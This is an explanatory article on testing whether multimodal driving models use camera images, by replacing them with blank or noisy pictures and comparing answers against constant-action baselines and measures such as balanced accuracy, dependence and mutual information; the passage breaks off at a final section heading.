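# Blank-camera tests of driving models: do they answer from the image or from the most common action?

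## What do driving models take in, and how could one answer without the camera?

Multimodal driving models are neural networks that take in camera images, text and, in many cases, readings of the vehicle's own motion. They output a manoeuvre, a path to drive or an answer about the scene. A blank-image test replaces the camera image with a blank one, usually all black or all grey, keeps the other inputs the same, and checks whether the output changes. The test is meant to measure visual grounding, which is whether the output depends on the relevant content of the image and not merely on an image being present.

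In a typical case from *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2-VL-72B whether an object at a stated position in the rear camera's view was turning left, going ahead or turning right. Qwen2-VL-72B is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. With the real photograph, it correctly answered "going ahead". With a completely black picture, it gave the same answer and explained that there were "no visible indicators of turning or stopping". GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers used as an automatic grader, gave each response 75 out of 100.

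One right answer among three options proves little, since a random guess would be right a third of the time. But the model's output did not label the answer as a guess, and the grader did not treat it as one. The model's other inputs may help explain where such an answer can come from.

### What the models receive

In that example, Qwen2-VL-72B worked as a question-answering model. The prompt described up to six camera pictures in a fixed order (three facing forward, three facing back), with positions in each picture running from 0 to 1, followed by the question. It did not include the car's speed. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) used a simpler setup, with one picture and one yes-or-no question, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. It tested six open-source models with the picture and with a blank in its place, and reports that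 the models still made confident driving decisions with the blank.

Other models choose a manoeuvre from a short list. De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, gave general-purpose VLMs a frame from a driving simulator and a prompt, and had them pick among actions such as SLOW, STRAIGHT and LEFT. The simulator had the exact distance to the car ahead, but the researchers never passed it to the models. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026), in *DrivingBench*, let general-purpose models use camera frames to control the steering and speed of a real Toyota Corolla on a parking-lot cone course. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, while none of the other three models got past halfway.

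Models that predict a path tend to receive the most information besides the picture. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are VLMs extended to output driving actions or a future path. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested one of these, the three-billion-parameter Impromptu-VLA, in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* At every step, the model received a single front-camera picture and a block of text with the vehicle's current state and its history over the previous three seconds. The information in that text is usually called ego status, which means the vehicle's own speed, acceleration, steering and recent positions, supplied as numbers or text. Many planners also receive a navigation command such as "turn left", because no camera can show where the passenger wants to go.

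Some systems fit more than one category. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists DriveLM as returning both a manoeuvre and a path, and Wayve's LINGO-2 as returning a description and a path. A blank-image test of what such a system writes about a scene may not show whether its path depends on the image, because the two outputs can rely on different inputs.

### Recorded drives and simulators

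How well a model does without the camera also depends on how researchers score it. In open-loop evaluation, they compare the model's predicted path with a recorded human drive. The usual measure is displacement error, the distance in metres between the predicted position and the human driver's position at the same moment. He et al. measured this error at one, two and three seconds ahead and averaged the results.

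In this setting the model's prediction never moves the car. At each new frame the model starts from the human driver's position, and its prompt contains the human's speed and recent positions. If the driver saw a red light and began to brake, those speeds and positions already reflect the braking, so in a blank-image test the model can correctly predict further braking without seeing the light.

Closed-loop evaluation lets the model drive in a simulator, so its actions change what follows. He and colleagues describe a simulated scene in which a stationary vehicle stands on the path that the human driver originally took. The model slowed down when it had the image, but without it the model did not react to the obstacle and stayed close to the old path. An open-loop score on the original recording, where nothing blocked the road, would have rated much the same path as good.

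Two datasets from the company Motional, nuScenes and nuPlan, recur in this work. nuScenes holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with six camera views and labels for the surrounding road users. Researchers mostly use it open-loop. The DriveLM question set, which shares its name with a model, adds driving questions and answers to nuScenes frames, and Xie and colleagues drew their questions from that set. nuPlan is much larger, with well over 1,000 hours of human driving from four cities, and comes with a closed-loop simulator that updates vehicle positions but does not render new camera images. A camera-based model therefore needs something else for a closed-loop test. For this, He and colleagues used NeuroNCAP, which produces photorealistic views of altered nuScenes scenes.

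### Four ways to be right without seeing

The **majority action** is the action that is correct most often in a dataset. On ordinary roads, it is usually going straight ahead. Xie and colleagues found that "going ahead" was the correct answer to about 78.6% of the DriveLM questions about the vehicle's own next movement, so a program that always printed "going ahead" would get that share right. A model can develop an **action prior**, a tendency to give certain actions regardless of the scene, from its training data or from general knowledge about traffic.

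The wording of a question can contain clues to the answer. Suppose the question is about the object at pixel (480, 520) in the front camera. Xie and colleagues show a response, given without visual information, that relies on sensible inferences from the coordinates alone. Because the point is near the centre of the image, the model infers that the object is likely a vehicle on the road, and therefore most probably going ahead.

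The answer options can also reveal the correct answer. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which is not about driving, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a five-option task with a fixed layout, where random guessing would score 20%. Few leaks are this obvious, but subtler ones also raise scores. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 53.8% on spatial questions from the text alone, 16.4 points above chance, compared with 58.8% for models given the images.

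A planner can predict a car's position without the camera by continuing its recent motion. At a steady 10 metres per second, the car will be 10, 20 and 30 metres further on after one, two and three seconds. If the car is braking at 1 metre per second squared, a prediction from speed alone overshoots by half the deceleration times the square of the time, or 0.5, 2 and 4.5 metres. But ego status normally includes acceleration, so the planner can remove this error as long as the braking stays constant.

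So it is not very surprising that Impromptu-VLA did almost as well in open-loop evaluation when He and colleagues removed the image without substituting a blank. Its mean displacement error from the human path rose from 0.311 to 0.333 metres, or 7.1%. Some planners have no camera input at all and use only ego status. Human drivers rely on their speed and heading too, and I would be wrong to call that cheating. But relying on these alone fails when something appears in the road that the vehicle has not yet responded to.

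**Scoring can reward a cautious default.** De Curtò and colleagues ran a policy that outputs SLOW at every step in a highway simulator. Over 32 episodes it travelled 514.4 metres on average and crashed once (3.1%). A scripted controller with access to the true positions of the other cars travelled 444.5 metres and crashed in 37.5% of episodes. The researchers point out that the script is a weak opponent because it drives straight at high speed by default. Even so, a model that had settled on SLOW would look competent on these figures. Always choosing STRAIGHT, the closest thing in this simulator to the majority action on real roads, led to a crash in every episode, so which blind answer scores well depends on the test.

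These sources can also lead to the same answer. In the question about the object behind the vehicle, "going ahead" was the most common sort of answer, and the coordinates put the object close to the centre of the frame, which also fits that answer. A single reply is not enough to tell which source produced it, or whether both did.

### The same problem in earlier research

Researchers met this problem a decade ago in visual question answering, where a model answers a free-form question about a picture. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the task with about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions, many of which could be answered without the picture. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, noted that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" scored 87% on those beginning "Do you see a". People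 had written the questions while looking at the images, so they seldom asked about a clock tower unless there was one. A question-only baseline, trained without images, scored 48.21%, against 60.36% for the best model with images. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested whether models given images varied their answers. For 56% of the 263 questions that each appeared with at least 25 images, one model gave the same answer for at least half of the images. They also replaced the real image representation with an averaged one in trained models, an early test similar to the blank-image test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, then split the data again so that the usual answers to each type of question differed between training and testing. The winner of the 2016 challenge scored 60.97%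 on the original split and 34.39% on the new one.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, group findings like these as shortcuts, which they define as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One image classifier recognised cows by the grass around them and failed on cows elsewhere. Another appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. In their oldest example, rats seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour but were smelling the paint. They advise testing how well a baseline can do without the features that a task is supposed to require, and not crediting a model with a higher ability where a shortcut explains the result. They add that a strong baseline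 does not show that networks are incapable of the higher ability. The question-only baseline applies this advice by training a separate model without pictures, to measure how well the dataset's questions can be answered without them. Blanking the camera of a finished driving model tests how far that particular model has learned to use the shortcuts its dataset allows.

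## How well does always giving the most common action score?

The simplest blind baseline ignores even the question and gives the same answer every time. Its score depends on how unevenly the correct answers are distributed, and in driving the imbalance is large. Most of this imbalance comes from driving itself, which, according to *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), consists of long periods in which the car just moves forward.

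### The answers in two driving datasets

DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about the vehicle's own behaviour ask for its steering and its speed together, so a full answer is something like "going straight and driving fast". Xie and colleagues counted the answers in the validation set, the part of the data that developers hold back for testing:

| Speed | Left | Slightly left | Straight | Slightly right | Right |
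|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 2 | 5 | 119 | 13 | 0 |
| Fast | 1 | 17 | 189 | 15 | 6 |
| Normal | 10 | 15 | 78 | 27 | 9 |
| Slow | 9 | 14 | 107 | 18 | 10 |
| Not moving | 0 | 0 | 135 | 0 | 0 |
| All speeds | 22 | 51 | 628 | 73 | 25 |

Going straight accounts for 628 of the 799 answers, so a program that always printed "going ahead" would score 78.6%, but only if the grader ignored speed. The most common full answer, which combines steering and speed, is straight and fast, and it is correct 189 times, or 23.7%. The 628 straight answers include 135 cases in which the vehicle was not moving. Without them, the share going straight is 74.2%.

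The training set has nearly the same share of straight answers (78.9% of 4,072), but its most common full answer is straight and not moving (879 cases) rather than straight and fast (855). A fair baseline would pick its constant answer from the training data, and would get only 16.9% of the full answers right on the validation set.

The answers to questions about other road users are even more lopsided. Xie and colleagues report that always answering "going ahead" can exceed 90% accuracy on these questions. They built a more balanced benchmark, in which "going ahead" is the correct answer to half of such questions. The open-source VLM LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 50% on them with every type of input, which suggests that it gave that answer every time.

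BDD-X is lopsided in another way. Its descriptions come from online workers, who watched driving videos and typed what the car was doing and, in a separate box, why (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018, *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*). In the action descriptions, forms of the word "stop" occur 6,879 times, "slow" 6,122 times and "forward" 4,322 times, against 1,912 for "turn". These are counts of words, not answers, and one description can contain several of these words. Xie and colleagues counted whole phrases and also found mostly stopping and going ahead, with few turns.

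A constant answer is hard to score with one number on BDD-X because the workers wrote in their own words. "Stops", "has stopped", "is stationary" and "is not moving" are all in the data, so the score would depend on whether the grader treats them as the same. The reasons are repetitive too, with "traffic" occurring 7,486 times, "light" 6,116 and "red" 3,979. A model that always wrote that the car is stopping because the light is red would presumably get both the action and the reason right fairly often.

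### What accuracy hides

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each with three possible answers. "Ahead" is correct for 786, "left" for 107 and "right" for 107. This example simplifies DriveLM's steering answers, which distinguish slight turns from full ones and include somewhat more right turns than left.

Let $p_k$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is $k$, and let $r_k$ be the share of those questions that a model gets right. With $K$ possible answers,

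$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k p_k r_k, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k.$$

Balanced accuracy is thus the accuracy on each correct answer separately, averaged so that common answers do not dominate.

A program that always answers "ahead" gets every "ahead" question right and every turn wrong. Its accuracy is 78.6%, and its balanced accuracy is (100 + 0 + 0)/3 = 33.3%, the same as random guessing among the three options.

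Another blind strategy is to guess in proportion to the frequencies, saying "ahead" at random 78.6% of the time and each turn 10.7% of the time. Then $r_k = p_k$, and the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_k p_k^2 = 0.786^2 + 0.107^2 + 0.107^2 \approx 0.641.$$

That is 14.5 points below the constant, with the same balanced accuracy of 33.3%. A program that ignores its input and gives answer $k$ with frequency $q_k$ has an expected accuracy of $\sum_k p_k q_k$. This is a weighted average of the $p_k$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. To do better, a program must use some information about the individual question.

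Suppose a model does use the image, and gets 95% of the "ahead" questions and half of the turns right. It answers about 747 "ahead" questions and 107 turns correctly, for an accuracy of 85.4%. This figure alone doesn't show that the model missed half the turns. It is only 6.8 points higher than the accuracy of always answering "ahead", because the model gains 107 turns but loses 39 "ahead" questions. The model's balanced accuracy is (95 + 50 + 50)/3 = 65%, nearly twice that of always answering "ahead".

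Accuracy can rank a better model below one that always gives the most common action. A model that got 75% of each kind of question right would score 75%, below the 78.6% for always giving the most common action, even though it would get about 160 turns right and the constant answer would get none.

Balanced accuracy fixes this, but a simple rule can still score well on it. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) introduces DriveAnswer, a question set built on nuScenes images. The 161 test questions in one part ask whether the vehicle should proceed, slow or stop, and the correct answer is "proceed" for 10, "slow" for 124 and "stop" for 27. Always answering "slow" gives 77.0% accuracy and 33.3% balanced accuracy. A rule that uses only the number of relevant road users gives 82.0% and 60.0%.

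Yet that rule gets none of the 27 "stop" questions right. Its two scores are possible only if it gets all 124 "slow" questions and 8 of the 10 "proceed" questions right. Balanced accuracy gives the 10 "proceed" questions as much total weight as the 124 "slow" ones, so each "proceed" question is worth 3.3 points. Balanced accuracy alone would make the rule seem partly competent at driving, so an evaluation should also report the accuracy for each answer.

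### Constant actions in a simulator

Always giving the same answer can also work well in simulated driving, as de Curtò and colleagues' always-SLOW policy did compared with their scripted controller. The table compares both with the other policies they ran, each for 32 episodes, in highway-env, a simple simulator of multilane traffic. The last column divides mean distance by mean speed, which gives a rough estimate of how long a car kept driving.

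| Policy | Mean distance (m) | Mean speed (m/s) | Mean reward | Episodes with a crash | Distance ÷ speed (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always SLOW | 514.4 | 20.1 | 19.64 | 1 (3.1%) | 25.6 |
| Scripted controller | 444.5 | 23.5 | 16.34 | 12 (37.5%) | 18.9 |
| Random action | 339.3 | 22.7 | 12.05 | 25 (78.1%) | 14.9 |
| Always LEFT | 211.3 | 25.0 | 6.92 | 28 (87.5%) | 8.5 |
| Always RIGHT | 197.0 | 25.0 | 7.01 | 32 (100%) | 7.9 |
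| Always STRAIGHT | 145.8 | 28.1 | 5.13 | 32 (100%) | 5.2 |

Always choosing SLOW gives the lowest speed but the longest distance, because the car stays on the road about five times as long as with STRAIGHT. One crash in 32 episodes gives only a rough estimate of the crash rate (the 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 16%), but the scripted controller's 12 crashes put its rate far above that range.

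The reward also favours driving for longer without crashing. According to highway-env's *Rewards* page, the reward usually combines a term for speed with a penalty for collisions, and the simulator rescales the total to between 0 and 1 so that no policy can gain by crashing early. By default, highway-env gives up to 0.4 for speed, rising from nothing at 20 metres per second to the full amount at 30, and up to 0.1 for keeping right. A collision subtracts 1. The raw total therefore runs from −1 to 0.5, and a car that doesn't crash gets at least 0, which rescales to two-thirds of the maximum reward at each step.

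The scripted controller is a weak baseline, so a better one might well outscore SLOW. De Curtò and colleagues consider the constants a more useful comparison because constants need no tuning.

The researchers also caution that the simulator has no true stop. highway-env's *Actions* page lists five commands: change lane left, change lane right, go faster, go slower and do nothing. The researchers' STOP and SLOW map to the same command and give identical results, so they report only one. The default target speeds in highway-env's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* are 20, 25 and 30 metres per second, so SLOW cannot slow the car below 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour).

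SLOW probably succeeds largely because it drives more slowly than the surrounding traffic. In highway-env's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*, random starting speeds range from 23 to 25 metres per second by default. A car doing 20 in that traffic tends to fall behind the vehicles ahead and seldom runs into them. The vehicles behind it are controlled by a car-following model that makes them brake. De Curtò and colleagues may have changed some of these defaults in their scenarios, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

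The same researchers also tested a simulated rover that could actually stop, and always choosing the most cautious action did badly there. When a VLM received blank pictures, it chose STOP at all 5,000 steps. The rover moved 0.2 metres on average and never reached its goal.

### Why the best constant changes

Always answering "going ahead" scores higher on DriveLM's steering questions than any other fixed answer, but always taking the nearest equivalent action in highway-env leads to a crash every time. One reason is that a wrong answer in DriveLM never causes a crash, while in a closed-loop simulator a policy that would work for most of a journey can still crash after five seconds.

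The labels also differ. "Going straight" in DriveLM describes only the steering, so it applies at any speed, even to a stationary car. In de Curtò and colleagues' tests, STRAIGHT and SLOW are alternatives, and the mean speed of 28.1 metres per second suggests that STRAIGHT makes the car accelerate. A driver who brakes for a queue without leaving the lane is going straight by DriveLM's labels, but SLOW would be the closest match in the simulator. DriveAnswer uses nuScenes images, as DriveLM does, but its most common answer is "slow" because it asks whether to proceed, slow or stop.

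The best action to repeat can change with the measure, even within one study. De Curtò and colleagues scored models in highway-env by how often their choices agreed with the scripted controller's. On that measure, always choosing STRAIGHT matched or beat each of the four small models they tested. In the rover simulator, always choosing LEFT reached the goal in 24 of 25 runs, compared with 23 for an instruction source that had access to the true state of the scene. Poor instructions did little damage there because a separate low-level controller had the obstacles' locations and steered around them.

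Each evaluation therefore needs its own constant-action baseline. De Curtò and colleagues ran every constant action from the same starting conditions, along with uniformly random choices and random draws from each model's own action frequencies. The draws from a model's own frequencies help identify models whose actions vary without following the scene. If a model chooses SLOW 60% of the time and STRAIGHT 40%, random draws in those proportions should score worse than the model. If they don't, the model's timing adds nothing to its score. The researchers also shuffled the order of each small model's actions while keeping the number of each the same. For two of the four models, agreement with the scripted controller did not fall.

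### Is it wrong to expect to go straight?

A preference for going straight is sensible. Without a picture, "ahead" is the best guess in the worked example, and guessing each action as often as it occurs scores lower. The preference should also count when there is a picture. Before the picture is taken into account, "ahead" is 786/107, or about 7.3, times as likely as "left". By Bayes' rule, a visual clue multiplies these odds by its frequency before "ahead" divided by its frequency before "left". A clue that is twice as common before left turns halves the odds, so "ahead" is still about 3.7 times as likely. Only a clue more than 7.3 times as common before left turns should change the answer.

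A model that uses the image well will also output "ahead" on most frames, so it will usually match a model that always outputs "ahead". The constant model is wrong every time on the rare frames where the image contains strong evidence for another action, such as a lorry standing across the lane.

Mistakes on those frames also tend to do the most harm, which accuracy does not reflect. The original multiple-choice data for *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026), a method for training VLMs to recognise dangerous events, had about 43,000 cases of normal driving, 9,000 near-collisions and 1,000 collisions. Always answering "normal" would be right 81% of the time and would miss all 10,000 dangerous cases. *VLM-AutoDrive* repeats the rarer cases in training to reduce this imbalance. Collisions are much rarer on ordinary roads, so the same answer would score even higher there.

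When some errors are worse than others, the most probable answer may not be the best one to give without seeing the image. With 1,000 collisions among 53,000 cases, a collision is unlikely in any given case. But if missing a collision is more than 52 times as bad as a false alarm, always raising the alarm is better than never raising it. A warning system that always raises the alarm would still be useless, and a system can avoid both kinds of error only if it has information about the particular scene.

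Testing whether a model's preference for going straight does harm requires frames in which going straight is wrong, and these are scarce. DriveLM's validation set has only 25 full right turns and 22 full left turns. If a model got about half of the right turns correct, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points either way. Merging categories gives larger groups, and *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* reports merging lane changes with turns to avoid an imbalance. However, the merged score no longer shows whether a model gets lane changes or turns wrong.

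## How is a blank-image test run, and what can its results show?

A model that scores higher than every constant answer may be using the text or the car's speed rather than the camera. A blank-image test can check this without retraining the model. The main difficulties are choosing what to replace the picture with and interpreting the result.

### Running the test

The steps below mostly follow de Curtò and colleagues, who worked with models that choose a manoeuvre.

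1. Choose the frames, and include some on which the usual action would be wrong. De Curtò and colleagues gave their larger models 144 simulator frames, drawn from light traffic, dense traffic, a merge and a blocked lane.
2. Fix everything except the picture. This covers the wording of the prompt, the ego status and navigation command if the model receives them, and the decoding settings, which govern how the model turns probabilities into words.
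3. Run every frame with its real picture, then do the same again.
4. Run every frame with the replacement picture.
5. Label each reply as an action, a refusal or unreadable text, and count only the actions as decisions.
6. Compare the replies frame by frame.

Adding a line to the prompt that tells the model the picture is missing changes the answers by itself, so a tester who adds it can no longer attribute a difference in answers to the picture alone. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave GPT-5.1 questions from three image benchmarks without the images. In one version they didn't mention the missing images, and in the other they told the model that there was no image and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the instruction on all three benchmarks. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the instruction in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally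 well in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were there.

Repeating the real picture measures the noise floor, which is how often a model's answer changes when the input doesn't. De Curtò and colleagues found that models on a provider's servers still varied with the temperature (how randomly a model picks each word) set to zero, which should in principle make them repeatable. The answers of one model, Kimi-K3, differed on 79% of frames. When a model runs on the tester's own computer, fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, helps. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared each altered run of four VLAs only with an unaltered run that had the same scene and seed.

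Refusals need to be reported separately because they can look like visual grounding. One model in de Curtò and colleagues' tests gave unreadable replies to 54 of the 144 blank frames but to only 1 of the real ones. Its output seemed to depend strongly on the picture when every reply was counted, but there was no dependence among the readable actions. A refusal is not evidence that the road scene affects which action the model picks, though it may well be the best response to a blank picture. Other replies are unreadable because the model writes out its reasoning first and hits the length limit before it reaches an answer. Two models lost 64% and 60% of their replies this way under a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments).

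A software fault can make a model appear to ignore its camera, because a picture that never reaches the model cannot affect the answer. De Curtò and colleagues checked whether pictures were loading properly in their four small models, and only one passed. They also wrote an ordinary program that estimated the distance to the car ahead from the pixels alone. Its average error was 9 centimetres, so the frames contained the information the VLMs needed.

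### What to put in place of the picture

De Curtò and colleagues used every replacement in this table except zeroed features.

| Replacement | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture again | Nothing | How often the model contradicts itself |
| Black or grey picture | The scene disappears, but there is still an image | Whether the answer needs a scene at all |
| Random pixels | The scene disappears, but there is still contrast and colour | The same, without a uniform surface |
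| No picture | The image and its place in the input disappear | Whether the text alone is enough |
| Zeroed visual features | The numbers computed from the image become zero | Whether later parts of the model use those numbers |
| Another frame of the same scene | The moment changes | Whether this particular frame matters |
| A frame from another scene | The whole situation changes | Whether the answer follows the type of scene |
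| Mirrored frame | Left and right change places | Whether LEFT and RIGHT actions change places too |

Models can respond very differently to a grey image than to no image. SmolVLM, the small model that passed the loading check, gave the same action as it did for the real frame 90% of the time when shown a grey image, but only 10% of the time when given no image.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps outside driving when they asked VLMs whether a named object was in a photograph. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96% with the photograph and 50%, no better than guessing, without it. It scored 81% with three-quarters of the photograph blacked out, and 60% with the photograph in a blend that was three-quarters noise. When the researchers added "unknown" as a possible answer, the model chose it for 81% of the noisy pictures and 5% of the blacked-out ones, but never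 when there was no picture. Testing only noisy pictures would therefore overstate how often the model answers "unknown" when visual evidence is missing.

Leaving the picture out is not always possible. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a blank image because the detection methods it evaluates need some internal representation of a picture. Leaving the picture out also changes the length of the input, not just its visual content.

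Random pixels keep the input the same length and can match the original in brightness and colour. The recipe in *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) takes the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of each colour channel $c$ in the real picture, then draws every new pixel value from a normal distribution with that mean and spread:

$$I_{\text{noise}}^{(c)}(x,y) \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_c, \sigma_c^2).$$

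Replacing the image with noise removes objects and outlines, but it may leave other visual clues. For example, a night scene becomes dark noise, which might be enough to answer a question about headlights. Plain grey would be a better replacement in that case.

Zeroing removes the image further inside the model. An encoder first turns the picture into a series of vectors, called visual tokens, and the tester sets them all to zero before the language part receives them. This avoids giving the encoder an unusual picture, but the language part has probably never received all-zero vectors. Deleting only some of the tokens may leave behind information about the deleted part of the picture because, as Lan and colleagues point out, the encoder may already have mixed information from different parts.

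Replacing the camera image with a frame from elsewhere keeps the input an ordinary picture, but the correct action may not change. Two frames of the same scene can both show a clear road, so a model that uses the image would still give the same answer. With a planner, the borrowed frame can also contradict the text, for instance by showing an open motorway when the ego status gives a speed of zero.

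The mirrored frame has a similar problem. If the prompt contains a steering angle or the command "turn left", the tester has to mirror that as well, so the picture is no longer the only change. De Curtò and colleagues avoided this because their models received no such text. Their simulator shows a horizontal road from above, so they flipped the picture top to bottom, which swaps the lanes without reversing the direction of travel. A mirror test also needs frames on which the model picks LEFT or RIGHT before they are mirrored, because a model that never turns cannot fail the test.

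### Why accuracy is not enough

In a hypothetical test of 100 frames, the correct action is "ahead" on 60, "left" on 20 and "right" on 20. Models P and Q both answer "ahead" whenever the image is blank, so both score 60% when every image is blanked.

With the real pictures, P still answers "ahead" every time and scores 60% again. Q also scores 60%. It answers "ahead" on 40 of the 60 frames where that is correct and picks a turn on the other 20. On the 40 frames where a turn is correct, it gets 20 right, says "ahead" on 10 and picks the wrong turn on 10. Q's answer matches its blank-image answer on only 50 frames, while P's matches on all 100.

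Measures based on overall accuracy cannot distinguish P from Q. Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, and it is 100% for both models. They also recommend reporting how much accuracy the images add, which is zero for both. Balanced accuracy does distinguish them. With images, Q scores 55.6% if it handles left and right turns equally well, and P scores 33.3%.

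The more direct approach is to compare the answers with each other. De Curtò and colleagues define

$$\text{dependence} = 1 - \text{agreement with blank},$$

which is 0 for P and 0.5 for Q. They then subtract the noise floor to get an adjusted value, and distrust any dependence that is no more than 1.5 times the noise floor.

A hypothetical model R shows why the noise floor matters. R also answers "ahead" to blank pictures, but it answers real ones at random, choosing "ahead" half the time and each turn a quarter of the time. The figures for R are expected averages.

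| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a blank picture | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy with the real picture | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Agreement with blank | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Dependence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noise floor | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Adjusted dependence | 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Cramér's V | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mutual information with the correct action (bits) | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Q and R give the same answer to the real image as to the blank one equally often, although only Q's answers depend on the road. Showing each real image twice reveals the problem with R, whose answer changes on 62.5% of frames.

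**Cramér's V** measures how strongly the frequency of each action depends on the kind of picture. The tester draws up a table with a row for each kind of picture and a column for each action, and works out the counts $E$ to expect if the kind of picture made no difference. With observed counts $O$, $N$ replies in total, and $m$ the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller,

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(m-1)}}.$$

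V runs from 0, when the frequencies are identical, to 1. For Q, the row for real pictures is 50 "ahead", 25 "left" and 25 "right", and the row for blank pictures is 100 "ahead". This gives $\chi^2 \approx 66.7$ over 200 replies, so V is about 0.58.

De Curtò and colleagues use V as their primary measure because dependence can be low even when a model uses the picture. They built an artificial policy that computed its action from the pixels and tested it on mostly symmetrical frames. Its V was 0.61, but its dependence was only 0.083, presumably because a grey picture is symmetrical too.

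But V has a gap too, as R shows, because it compares totals and ignores which action went with which frame. The adjusted value can mislead in the other direction. R matches its fixed blind answer 50% of the time and itself only 37.5%, so its adjusted value is negative even though a real picture plainly changes its behaviour. Kimi-K3 had much the same profile, with a dependence of 0.77, an adjusted value of −0.021 and a V of 0.30. De Curtò and colleagues class it as random with respect to the visual input. That seems a fair verdict on its driving, but I would not read the negative value as proof that replacing the picture had no effect.

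**Mutual information** checks whether the action follows the scene. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an action $A$ and the distance $G$ to the car ahead,

$$I(A;G) = \sum_{a,g} p(a,g)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,g)}{p(a)\,p(g)}.$$

If half the frames show a near car and half a distant one, a model that brakes for every near car and for no distant one scores 1 bit, and a model that brakes at random scores 0. De Curtò and colleagues sorted the distances into four equal groups before calculating the score. A finite sample nearly always gives a score slightly above zero by chance, so they also shuffled the frames 5,000 times to see how large a score chance could produce. One model's score of 0.106 bits was not unusually high compared with the shuffled scores.

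Mutual information would be just as high for a model that braked for distant cars and drove on towards near ones as for a model that did the reverse. De Curtò and colleagues therefore also required the typical distance for braking to be smaller than for proceeding, and ran a separate test for cars closer than 18 metres. With a planner, the ego status can carry information about the distance, so the tester should calculate mutual information for the blank runs too.

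These figures are all less precise than they would be with 144 independent frames. The frames came from only 12 combinations of scenario and random seed, and neighbouring frames from one drive look alike. De Curtò and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole episodes to calculate their confidence intervals.

### When the output is a path

Two paths are almost never identical, so agreement has to become a distance. The obvious choice is to see whether the displacement error from the human path grows. He and colleagues do this with a relative change,

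$$D = \frac{M_{\text{altered}} - M_{\text{real}}}{|M_{\text{real}}|},$$

where $M$ is the model's score on the benchmark. It has the same flaw as accuracy in the case of P and Q. Suppose a planner's path runs half a metre to the left of the human one with the real picture, and half a metre to the right with a blank. Its error is 0.5 metres both times and $D$ is zero, but the path has moved a full metre.

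Manalu and colleagues measure the average distance between a model's path with blank cameras and its path with working ones. Across their models and datasets, this distance was between 2.37 and 3.28 metres. A larger distance means that the path moved more, which does not imply that the driving got worse.

Some researchers compare other changes with how far blanking the cameras moves a model's path. If rewriting the model's stated reasoning moves the path a fifth as far, they report 20%. This makes models that behave differently easier to compare, but it relies on the response to blank cameras being a sensible unit. If a model responds to them with an emergency stop, for example, every other influence on its path will look small.

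### Reading an unchanged answer

If a model outputs the same action with and without the scene, it is fairly safe to infer that it did not need the scene to produce that action on that frame. In this practical sense it was not using the image, though it may still have processed it. Of Q's 50 unchanged answers, 40 were on frames where "ahead" was correct, and Q may have detected a clear road and output its default action for that reason. The other 10 were on turns, where the image contained a reason to answer differently. Unchanged answers are stronger evidence that a model ignores the image on frames like these, where the default action is wrong.

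A model's confidence can also change when its answer doesn't. For yes-or-no questions, Lan and colleagues tracked the margin $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$. If the probability of "yes" drops from 95% to 60%, the margin falls from 2.9 to 0.4, but the model still answers "yes". They found that covering the object in question often reduced the margin without changing the answer. A tester with access to the probabilities should record them, though a car that acts only on the answer will behave the same unless the answer changes.

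### Reading a changed answer

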